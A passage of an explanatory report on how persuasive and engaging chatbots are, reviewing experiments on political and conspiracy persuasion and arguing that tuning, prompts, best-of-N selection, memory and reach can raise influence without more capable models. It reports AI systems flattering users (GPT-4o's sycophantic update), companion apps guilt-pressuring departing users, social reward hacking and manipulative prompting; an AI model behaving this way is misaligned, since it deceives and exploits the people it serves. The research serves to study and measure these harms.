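# How persuasive and engaging chatbots are, and why their influence may grow without more capable models

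## What makes a chatbot compelling, and how it is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models. These models learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which enables them to answer messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, estimated that almost a billion people used such systems in daily life. It also estimated that tens of millions used "AI companion" apps, which offer friendship or romance.

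A conversation with a chatbot can change what someone believes or does, and it can make them want to keep talking. Compellingness here means the strength of either effect.

Even a simple program can make people want to keep talking. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a program that picked a keyword from a typed sentence and returned it in a stock question, in the style of a psychotherapist. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users confided in ELIZA even after Weizenbaum explained that it understood nothing, and a secretary who had watched its development for months asked for privacy to talk to it.

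### How a chatbot is built, and what an operator can change

Developers build a chatbot in stages, starting with the base model. They train a neural network on a vast collection of text, adjusting the strength of its internal connections to improve its predictions of that text. This training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The base model can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent way of responding to a user.

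Post-training is one thing that can make a chatbot compelling. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does it. OpenAI first trains the base model on example replies written by people or other models. The model then answers many prompts, and OpenAI scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the chatbot talks.

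The operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to the public, gives the trained model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. The operator writes these in plain language and can change them without retraining the model. The operator also builds a product around the model, with a chat window, perhaps web search and a voice, and often a memory of earlier conversations. Memory lets the chatbot personalise its replies using what it has stored about the user.

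Only changing the base model requires a new giant training run. A developer such as OpenAI can change everything built on top of it whenever it wants, including the post-training, system prompt and product design. A firm that rents access to someone else's model can write its own system prompt and design its own product. Some developers also release models for anyone to download, which lets outsiders do the post-training too.

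OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, show how quickly these layers can change. In the year after launching the model in May 2024, the company released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. The update of 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them more than the facts warranted. Late on 27 April, two days after finishing the rollout, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

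Such changes can be deliberate. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode to illustrate a common fear that a company in control of the system prompt or the training could steer what millions of users believe, much less visibly than Grok did.

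### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's attitude, belief or action through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the taxonomy that Google DeepMind's researchers have since used in their tests. In this taxonomy, persuasion is influence that its target could, at least in theory, resist. Other forms of influence include coercion, which uses threats or other incentives that nobody could be expected to resist, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances.

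The taxonomy divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception, which causes a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Playing on someone's guilt can also be manipulation, even if everything said is true.

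Rational persuasion can lead to harm. For example, a sound argument may convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal when neither party knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. On many philosophical accounts, manipulation wrongs its target even when the outcome is good, because it fails to respect the person's ability to think the matter through. Other moral considerations may outweigh that wrong, but they do not remove it.

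El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client's body. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) point to the selective use of facts. Each statement in an argument may be true even though the selection is one-sided, and it is not obvious which side of the distinction such an argument falls on.

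Intent adds a further difficulty, because many definitions of manipulation require that the manipulator intends to influence the victim covertly, and researchers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. Jones and Bergen describe a way around this, which is to ask how the behaviour arose. A chatbot may produce persuasive language because its training text contained a lot of it, because post-training rewarded it, or because someone instructed it to. An investigator can check these explanations without settling whether the model has intentions.

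People who score conversations for manipulation often disagree with one another. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored 17 conversations from 1 to 5 and gave the same score to only six of them (35.3%). Their scores still separated the chatbots with manipulative instructions from the others almost perfectly. *CogManip* (2026) collected human scores for 1,680 dialogues and found that annotators had very different scoring habits, with some annotators' scores ranging from 0 to 120. Even after the researchers put the scores on a common scale, the correlation between the human scores and an AI judge's was 0.459, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 none. Raters can evidently recognise blatant cases, but an exact percentage of manipulative replies deserves more caution because it depends a good deal on who, or what, did the rating.

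A chatbot that uses more manipulative tactics does not necessarily have more influence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two system prompts gave the model a hidden goal. One told it to pursue the goal with specific manipulative tactics, and the other told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. In conversations about public policy, an AI judge looked for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under the manipulative prompt and in 8.8% under the other. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how often people's policy views moved. Appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less belief change, but this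 was an exploratory finding and cannot show that the appeals backfired.

Most experiments therefore measure how much people were influenced, but not how much of that influence came from good reasons. Below, "persuasion" covers influence through good reasons and by other means, as it does for El-Sayed and colleagues and for Jones and Bergen. "Manipulation" means only influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

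### Engagement and companionship

Engagement is how much people use a chatbot. Researchers and companies measure it by conversation length, return visits or time spent. Companionship use means talking to a chatbot for company, emotional support, friendship or romance, even if the product isn't sold for that purpose. For example, a person who asks a general assistant for help with a spreadsheet and then stays to talk about a divorce is now using it for companionship.

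Engagement and persuasion can occur separately. Someone may talk to a chatbot every evening without changing any opinions, and a participant in an experiment may change an opinion in ten minutes and never return. We cover them together because each could plausibly strengthen the other. Frequent use gives a chatbot more chances to persuade, and people may give more weight to advice from a chatbot they are fond of. Engagement can also involve manipulation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that, across five companion apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to users who said goodbye put emotional pressure on them.

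### What "without new capabilities" means

More capable models may well be more compelling. A narrower question is how far chatbots' influence could grow with existing models. Here, "without new capabilities" means that the base model stays the same, or is replaced by one that is no better at general tasks such as reasoning, coding and answering science questions. Influence could then grow through changes to the post-training, the system prompt, the product or the way people use it, including how many people use it and how often.

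One objection is that if a company tunes a model to persuade and it then persuades better, the model has gained a new capability. Much of the field talks this way. A speaker in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines persuasion as a capability of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise counts improvements from post-training as capability gains, and says they make up a growing share of the total.

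The objection is fair as a point about wording, but for practical reasons this report uses "capabilities" to mean general ability and counts a gain in persuasion from tuning alone as a gain in compellingness. If influence rose only with general ability, evaluators could test each new model on release and expect little to change until the next one. But if tuning and settings can also raise it, influence can grow between releases, including through changes made by operators who could never afford to train a base model.

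A chatbot's persuasiveness is sometimes hard to separate from its general capability. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had two versions of GPT-4o argue for political positions. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. The researchers treat the two as equal in scale and different only in post-training, but they could not see what OpenAI had changed, and the later version may also have become better at other things. A cleaner test would keep the model the same and, for instance, have a second model choose the most promising of several candidate replies.

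### Control groups and effect sizes

To measure how much a chatbot persuades people, researchers randomly assign them to a treated group, which has a persuasive conversation with the chatbot, or a control group, which does not. The control group is needed because people may support a policy more strongly after the conversation for other reasons, such as that day's news or having answered the same question twice. These influences should affect both groups alike, so the difference in support between the groups at the end estimates the conversation's effect.

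An active control gives the comparison group a conversation too, but on an unrelated topic. Velez and colleagues had some participants talk with a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The control group chatted with a chatbot about impressions of autumn. Both groups spent time typing messages to a chatbot, so that experience cannot explain a difference in their views on basic income.

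The choice of comparison changes what a result means. Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbot with information cards slanted in the same direction, so their results show what a conversation adds to reading one-sided material. This is a harder test than comparing the chatbot with a chat about autumn. In their health study, the chatbot without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The chatbot may still have influenced people, but less than the cards did on this measure.

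Studies report the size of an effect mainly in two ways. One is in percentage points, which measure a difference on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, if a chatbot argues for free bus travel, and the people who talked to it then rate the idea 58 out of 100 on average while a control group rates it 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Because this is an average, it could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot. Researchers also use percentage points to compare the share of people who do something, such as sign a petition. In that case, an effect of 8 points means that 8 more people in every 100 signed.

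A standard-deviation effect makes different scales comparable. The standard deviation measures how widely answers normally spread around their average, and the calculation is:

effect = (treated average − control average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the treated group averages 3.3 on a question with answers from 1 to 5, the control group averages 3.0 and the standard deviation is 1. The effect is 0.3 standard deviations. If people's answers were closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same difference would be an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. A large effect can therefore reflect a big shift or a group whose answers were close together to begin with.

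The choice of scale also affects how impressive a finding sounds. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes to basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The researchers also treated answers to one of their three questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as votes, with only supporters voting yes. By that measure, the conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Half a point is enough to turn a neutral answer into mild support, which changes a vote because neutral answers count as no.

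Each of these figures is an estimate, and researchers usually give a 95% confidence interval to show how precise it is. The interval for the 0.36 estimate was 0.305 to 0.412. If the researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero means that the data are compatible with no effect.

Researchers measure engagement in terms such as minutes, messages and the share of users who come back the next day. Expressing effects in standard deviations can put these measures on the same statistical scale as changes in opinion, but it does not show whether an extra hour a week with a chatbot matters more than a half-step change of opinion about basic income.

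## Theory: why influence could grow while models stay the same

An experiment on one conversation measures how far that conversation moves people. A chatbot's influence on a whole population also depends on how many people use it and how often the subject comes up. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make this argument about elections. Voters have to receive a message before they can accept it, and most experiments skip that step by paying people to take part. Their reasoning leads to a simple formula:

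total influence = people reached × relevant conversations per person × effect per conversation

A relevant conversation is one that concerns the belief or behaviour being studied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot reaches 10 million adults, that each has three relevant conversations a year, all about rent control, and that each conversation raises support for it by 0.5 points on a 100-point scale. The total effect is 15 million person-points a year, or 1.5 points per user. The operator keeps the same base model, but the audience grows to 15 million, each user discusses rent control twice as often, and a new system prompt raises the effect of each conversation to 0.6 points. The total is now 54 million person-points a year, 3.6 times as much. A researcher who tested single conversations before and after these changes would find that the effect per conversation had grown by only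 a fifth.

### Do the effects add up?

Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations assumes that the tenth conversation moves a person as far as the first and that nothing wears off in between. Both assumptions look doubtful. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards, but only about 5 points of that rise remained five weeks later. If the effects added up, ten conversations would raise support by 130 percentage points, which is impossible.

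A better model lets each effect fade. Let e be the immediate effect and r the fraction of it that remains when the next conversation takes place. After many conversations, the total effect just after the latest one approaches:

e + re + r²e + … = e ÷ (1 − r)

With e = 13 and r = 5/13, one conversation every five weeks leads to a limit of about 21 points, or 1.6 times the effect of a single conversation. At the same rate of fading, weekly conversations would raise r to about 0.83 and the limit to nearly six times the effect of a single conversation. In practice the total would stop well short of that, because a chatbot cannot convert the same person twice. If each conversation persuaded 5% of the remaining opponents (another invented number), ten conversations would persuade about 40% of them rather than 50%. The fading model is also a guess, since one follow-up survey is not enough to determine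 the shape of the decline.

Other conversations may shift a person's beliefs in the opposite direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. This raised belief substantially, but later corrections reversed the effect. When people hear from several sources, the formula therefore needs to give opposing effects opposite signs.

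Multiplying the average number of conversations by the average effect of each can also give the wrong total. It overstates the total if the heaviest users are the hardest to persuade, and understates it if they are lonely people who trust the chatbot most. Total influence could also grow faster than the number of conversations if each conversation made the next one more persuasive. Chen and colleagues think this is very likely as users come to trust chatbots and form one-sided bonds with them, although they measured only single conversations.

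### Tuning for persuasion

The most direct way to increase a chatbot's influence per conversation is to tune it for influence. Operators may want to sell products, keep subscribers or promote a cause. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) attributes the problem to the priorities of the companies that own the platforms rather than to the technology itself. If tuning matters, two chatbots with the same base model should differ in persuasiveness when tuned differently, and one could become more persuasive without scoring higher on general tests.

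Some settings that affect a chatbot's influence are ordinary, such as the message length an operator chooses. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that coached human experts could match an AI once the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Settings can also reduce influence. When Costello and colleagues told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

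Best-of-N selection can make a chatbot more persuasive without retraining it. The chatbot writes N candidate replies to the same message, a reward model predicts how persuasive each will be, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The same method works for engagement if the reward model predicts whether the user will keep talking.

Suppose the persuasiveness of replies follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of the best of N independent replies is:

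m(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that one reply falls below x. The formula covers each possible value x of the best reply. Any of the N candidates could be the one at x, and the other N − 1 must all fall below it.

The best of 4 candidates averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 12 averages 1.63. Tripling the number of candidates roughly triples the work of writing them but adds only 0.60 standard deviations. Even the best of 100 averages just 2.51.

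Real gains are smaller because reward models make mistakes and because one model's replies to one message tend to resemble each other. Let σ be the standard deviation of persuasiveness across replies, c the correlation between candidates for the same message, and ρ the correlation between the reward model's scores and the candidates' true persuasiveness. If all of these follow normal distributions, the expected gain is:

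gain = ρ × √(1 − c) × σ × m(N)

With invented values of ρ = 0.3 and c = 0.75, choosing from 12 candidates gains about 0.24σ instead of 1.63σ. If one σ equaled 2 points of opinion change, the gain would be about half a point. The operator can repeat the selection at every turn, so the gain over a whole conversation might be larger. But a larger N also makes it more likely that the chosen reply is one the reward model scored too high.

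### Selection by approval

A chatbot can become more appealing without anyone intending it. A company may train it on users' ratings, or keep whichever version brings more people back. Either practice favours behaviour that people enjoy, regardless of its other effects.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls one possible result "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean. In the social version, the system uses social cues, for example by flattering the user, to get longer conversations, personal disclosures or good ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists engagement targets and commercial incentives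 among the possible causes of harmful behaviour, as hypotheses to test. It cites XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

If this mechanism is at work, training chatbots on approval should make them flatter people without being asked, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update. It should also increase return visits more reliably than it changes minds, because the easiest way to please people is often to agree with them. Such agreement would probably strengthen the opinions users already hold.

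People notice and dislike crude flattery, which limits how far this can go, and OpenAI soon withdrew its update. Subtler flattery could last longer, and a company that watches only ratings and return visits would have little reason to remove it.

### Memory, voice and attachment

AI alignment usually means making a system act on people's goals and values, and much alignment research treats those goals as settled before a person starts using the system. Kirk and colleagues propose adding "socioaffective alignment". They argue that a long relationship with an AI changes what the person wants and how they judge the AI's behaviour. A system could then earn a user's approval partly by changing the user. They ask developers to assess both the system and how it affects users over time, including their independence and their relationships with other people.

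They also explain why product features could deepen such a relationship. They take three conditions for a relationship from human psychology: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is easily replaceable, and past meetings influence later ones. A chatbot that starts afresh each time barely meets any of them. Memory links one conversation to the next, and personalisation makes switching to a different chatbot feel like a loss. Speech encourages people to treat a system as humanlike and trustworthy. Chatbots that send the first message also directly increase the number of conversations.

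If this account is right, the same model will create stronger bonds with memory than without it, and the gap will widen over weeks, so an experiment lasting one session would miss most of it. Kirk and colleagues add that studies of single exchanges may underestimate persuasion within a relationship, because people more readily accept advice from those they feel close to. Their evidence comes from relationships between humans, so it makes the prediction plausible for chatbots but doesn't confirm it.

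In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) makes a more specific argument based on attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, suffers when separated from them, turns to them for comfort and gets from them the confidence to explore the world. De Freitas finds signs of all four in users of AI companions, though he calls the evidence about exploration the most tentative. He describes companions as "hyper attachment" objects because they respond, seem to understand, validate people's feelings without appearing to judge, and are always available, a combination few friends can offer.

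Product design seems to affect how close people feel to a chatbot. De Freitas cites research in which users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. But different kinds of people may choose each product, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the product itself.

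De Freitas also argues that AI companions can exploit users' urge to care for others. When a user tries to leave and the companion acts hurt, leaving means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. He predicts that making users more attached, for example through personalisation or repeated conversations, will make guilt appeals better at keeping them in the conversation. He also predicts that feeling responsible for the AI will help explain why some users replace human company with it, even after researchers account for users' desire for comfort.

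In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari describe AI companions as "simultaneously superior and submissive", with enormous charm and no needs of their own. They question whether people can meaningfully consent to such a relationship when the alternative may be no relationship at all. They also report that sexual role-play was the second most popular use in a million ChatGPT logs. This is evidence of demand, but showing addiction would require evidence that people struggle to stop. Knox and colleagues point out that relationships with companions also have no natural end. A human friend may move away or die, but an app can stay on someone's phone indefinitely.

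However, the novelty of chatbots may wear off. Psychologists have found that people tend to like something more over the first few exposures and then less. De Freitas notes that companions relieved loneliness throughout a week of daily use, but that the relief did not build up from one session to the next. The month-long trials have data on this habituation. Attachment also doesn't guarantee persuasion. Many people love their parents but have argued with them about politics for decades without changing their minds.

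### Barnes's argument about time

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes published a report on the risks of AI persuasion. Barnes doubted that short conversations could easily change important beliefs. Human ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly, so evolution should have left few simple tricks that work on people. Political campaigns also have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

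Barnes argued that friends and partners probably have much more influence because they spend so much time with a person. A chatbot can give millions of people that kind of attention, which human persuaders can give to very few. Barnes imagined a companion chatbot as influential as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and an assistant that people trusted over their friends on questions they could not check themselves.

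Such a chatbot could maintain its influence without permanently changing anyone's mind, as long as people trusted it enough to come back before the effect faded. In the fading model above, this means keeping r high through frequent contact.

Barnes also thought it would be easy to train AI to persuade, because conversations are short and the trainer can ask people afterwards whether they changed their minds. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. But people's answers straight after a conversation may not reflect what they believe or do a month later, and data on lasting change is harder to collect. In estimates Barnes called "very made-up", the companion and the assistant each had a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and an AI that could win such trust in a single encounter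 had a 15% chance.

One commenter thought the report paid too much attention to exotic possibilities. They described a world where heavier use of existing language models made censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. Another commenter, Wei Dai, said the gap between training for persuasion and training for correctness would be widest in philosophy, where people can report being persuaded but there is no agreed test of who is right.

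The argument about time has become more pressing as more people use chatbots. *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, a Falling Walls interview with the researcher Kobi Hackenburg, gives a figure of 900 million people who talk with a chatbot every week. If reach and frequency matter as Barnes supposed, total influence should grow with use even while experiments keep finding the same effect per conversation. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) accepts that AI is only about as persuasive as humans in many contexts, but worries that it could let a few powerful actors dominate.

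### The attention bottleneck

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) agrees that chatbots can persuade but calls this the "easy" part. He says it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. He expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, for both good and bad purposes. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon adds that people distrust political messages in general and find reasons to dismiss information they dislike. If they come to see a chatbot as partisan, they may treat it like a newspaper from the other side.

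Chen and colleagues' attempt to recruit an audience shows how hard it can be to get people's attention. They bought adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (less than 1%) sent at least two messages. Showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce an estimated 57,000 votes.

The same researchers estimated that persuasion costs $48 to $74 per voter by chatbot and $100 by video advert, but their assumptions favour chatbots. They assumed that a chatbot would work as well in the real world as in their experiment, but that an advert would keep only 1% of its experimental effect, the lowest of 12 experts' estimates. At the median estimate of 14%, the advert would cost about $7 per voter.

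The attention problem is much smaller for a company whose chatbot people already use. It doesn't need to buy adverts to start a conversation, because users come with questions about their health, work and relationships. But few of those questions concern any particular cause. The company can wait for the cause to come up, which keeps the middle term of the formula low, or steer towards it and risk annoying people. Simon's argument therefore applies most strongly to a campaign with a new chatbot, and less to the owner of a popular assistant.

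Real-world evidence so far supports the sceptics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably does not carry over outside the lab. This is evidence against dramatic effects, but weaker evidence against a shift of one or two points across millions of users, which would be very hard to detect without a control group.

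People would still resist persuasion even if a chatbot already had their attention. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week field experiment, covert persuasion had little effect on political views, although people were already using the chatbot. But political views may be unusually hard to change. Someone who asks which mattress to buy, or whether chest pain can wait until Monday, often has no settled opinion.

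## Survey experiments: how far one conversation moves opinions

Researchers know much more about how one persuasive conversation affects people than about how many such conversations take place. Velez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence on political persuasion by chatbots comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot and question them before and after.

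### The standard design

A participant starts by rating a statement, such as "the minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour", often on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, researchers use the system prompt to instruct the chatbot which side to argue, and often include the participant's rating and reasons so that the chatbot can respond to them. After a few rounds of messages, the participant rates the statement again. The control group answers the same questions, with an unrelated chat or video in between.

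The first rating lets researchers have the chatbot argue against whatever the participant already thinks. It also makes the estimate more precise, because researchers can compare people who started with similar views. But it can't replace the control group, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. In an invented example, average agreement falls from 80 to 65 in the treated group and from 80 to 78 in the control group, so the effect of the conversation is 13 points rather than 15.

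Hackenburg and colleagues used this design with 19 models and almost 77,000 people, but the field's landmark study is an earlier, smaller one on conspiracy theories.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had failed because they were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons. Many psychologists have instead explained these beliefs by the needs they meet, such as a wish for certainty or for feeling unique, in which case evidence should make little difference.

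In the first study, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers kept only participants who rated their statement above the midpoint. The treated group then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which tried to rebut the evidence they had given. They knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

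Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). After the conversation, 27.4% of the treated group rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In a second study, the researchers dropped an opening questionnaire about 15 well-known conspiracy theories, in case it had suggested ideas to participants. They also disabled copying and pasting so that participants couldn't easily use a chatbot to write their answers. The effect was 12.3 points in this study and 11 points in a further sample from a survey company whose participants tend to pay less attention.

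The conversations had less effect on people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. Their belief fell by about 6 points, with an interval from almost zero to 11. People who trusted generative AI more at the start changed their minds more.

The 16.8-point drop equals 1.15 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of only about 15 points. Because the study admitted only believers, their ratings probably varied less than the general public's would, which makes the standardised effect look larger.

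Later trials have confirmed the effect. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes one in which belief fell by about 12 points, whether the researchers introduced the chatbot as an AI or as a human expert. In November 2026, Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg published the first release of the AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite its pooled figure for conspiracy theories, an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, which is well under half of the 1.15 in the first study. Some of the gap may come from different ways of calculating the standard deviation, but the pooled figure is the better guide to what a new trial would find, because the studies that first draw attention to a field often have unusually large effects.

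In four later experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories and found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the chatbots that promoted a theory as more informative and collaborative than the ones that debunked it, and came away from those conversations with more trust in AI. Debunking did, however, produce more of the very large changes of mind.

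### Candidates in three elections

A voter's choice of candidate should be harder to change, since it often depends on party loyalty and the voter has already heard months of campaigning. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025). Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned thousands of people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates.

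In the American experiment, participants talked with a chatbot about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris for about six minutes. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the chatbot moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already had firm opinions about Trump and Harris, but the experiments also differed in their voters, candidates and timing, so the comparison can't establish the reason.

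As Simon notes, the chatbot's persuasive effect seemed to come mostly from relevant facts and evidence. Some of those claims were wrong, and Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, point out that errors were more common when the chatbot supported right-wing positions. The errors occurred even when the researchers had told the chatbot to stay truthful, so an operator could mislead voters without intending to.

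Lin and colleagues also reported that the conversations moved voters more than video adverts typically do. But they took the advert figures from earlier experiments with other participants, as Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. People who took part in an advert study in 2016 might also have responded differently to a chatbot than Lin's participants did. A fairer comparison would test adverts and chatbots on people from the same sample.

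### Leading models against campaign adverts

Chen, Kalla and Le ran such a test in August 2025. They recruited 12,988 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One of their two topics was whether undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing in favour, some talked with one of four chatbots that also argued in favour, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

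The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. The second topic was raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, which the chatbots opposed. A technical fault left the human video blank, so the researchers used the effect of an advert from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. By that estimate, the advert moved 5.9% of people, compared with 13.6% for the chatbots. This comparison is indirect, like the one by Lin and colleagues, but the chatbots again had the larger effect.

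These figures look much bigger than the four points for American voters partly because they count people who moved into support (or, for the minimum wage, out of it) rather than average movement along a scale. The chatbots also had more time to persuade people. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, while the advert was over within a minute.

In November 2025 the researchers tested four models on another 6,157 people, and this time the chatbots argued against the side each participant had taken. Half of the chatbots had a plain prompt to persuade, and half had an "information" prompt to persuade with facts and evidence. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

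| Model | Both prompts together | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Overall, Claude persuaded the most people and Grok the fewest, and an earlier Claude model had also come first in August. The intervals around these averages are wide (Claude's runs from about 9 to 29) because effects differed a lot between topics and sides. The estimates for the minimum wage are more precise, and the gap there between Claude (16.7) and Grok (10.7) is unlikely to be due to chance.

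The models' ranking still depends on the prompt. GPT-5 had the largest estimate in the table with the plain prompt, but the information prompt cut its effect almost in half. A test of only the plain prompt would therefore have ranked GPT-5 as the most persuasive model. Grok 4 was not always last either, since in August GPT-4.1 moved slightly fewer people than Grok 4 did on the minimum wage.

All four models had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position. Claude moved 26.2% of people who started out opposed to a policy and 11.8% of those who started out in favour. Each participant heard the side they disagreed with, so it is unclear from these data whether the liberal arguments were better or the people who heard them were easier to persuade.

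Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive. Their earlier study with other colleagues, which tested an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. That fits their conclusion, but companies also changed their post-training in the meantime, and the experiments can't separate the effects of capability and post-training. Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, about double the score of OpenAI's o3 model from a few months earlier, but it came last at persuasion. General capability may well help, but it doesn't determine how persuasive a model will be.

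### What weakens the effect

A short warning can considerably reduce a chatbot's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a few sentences before the conversation, explaining that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may have been prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

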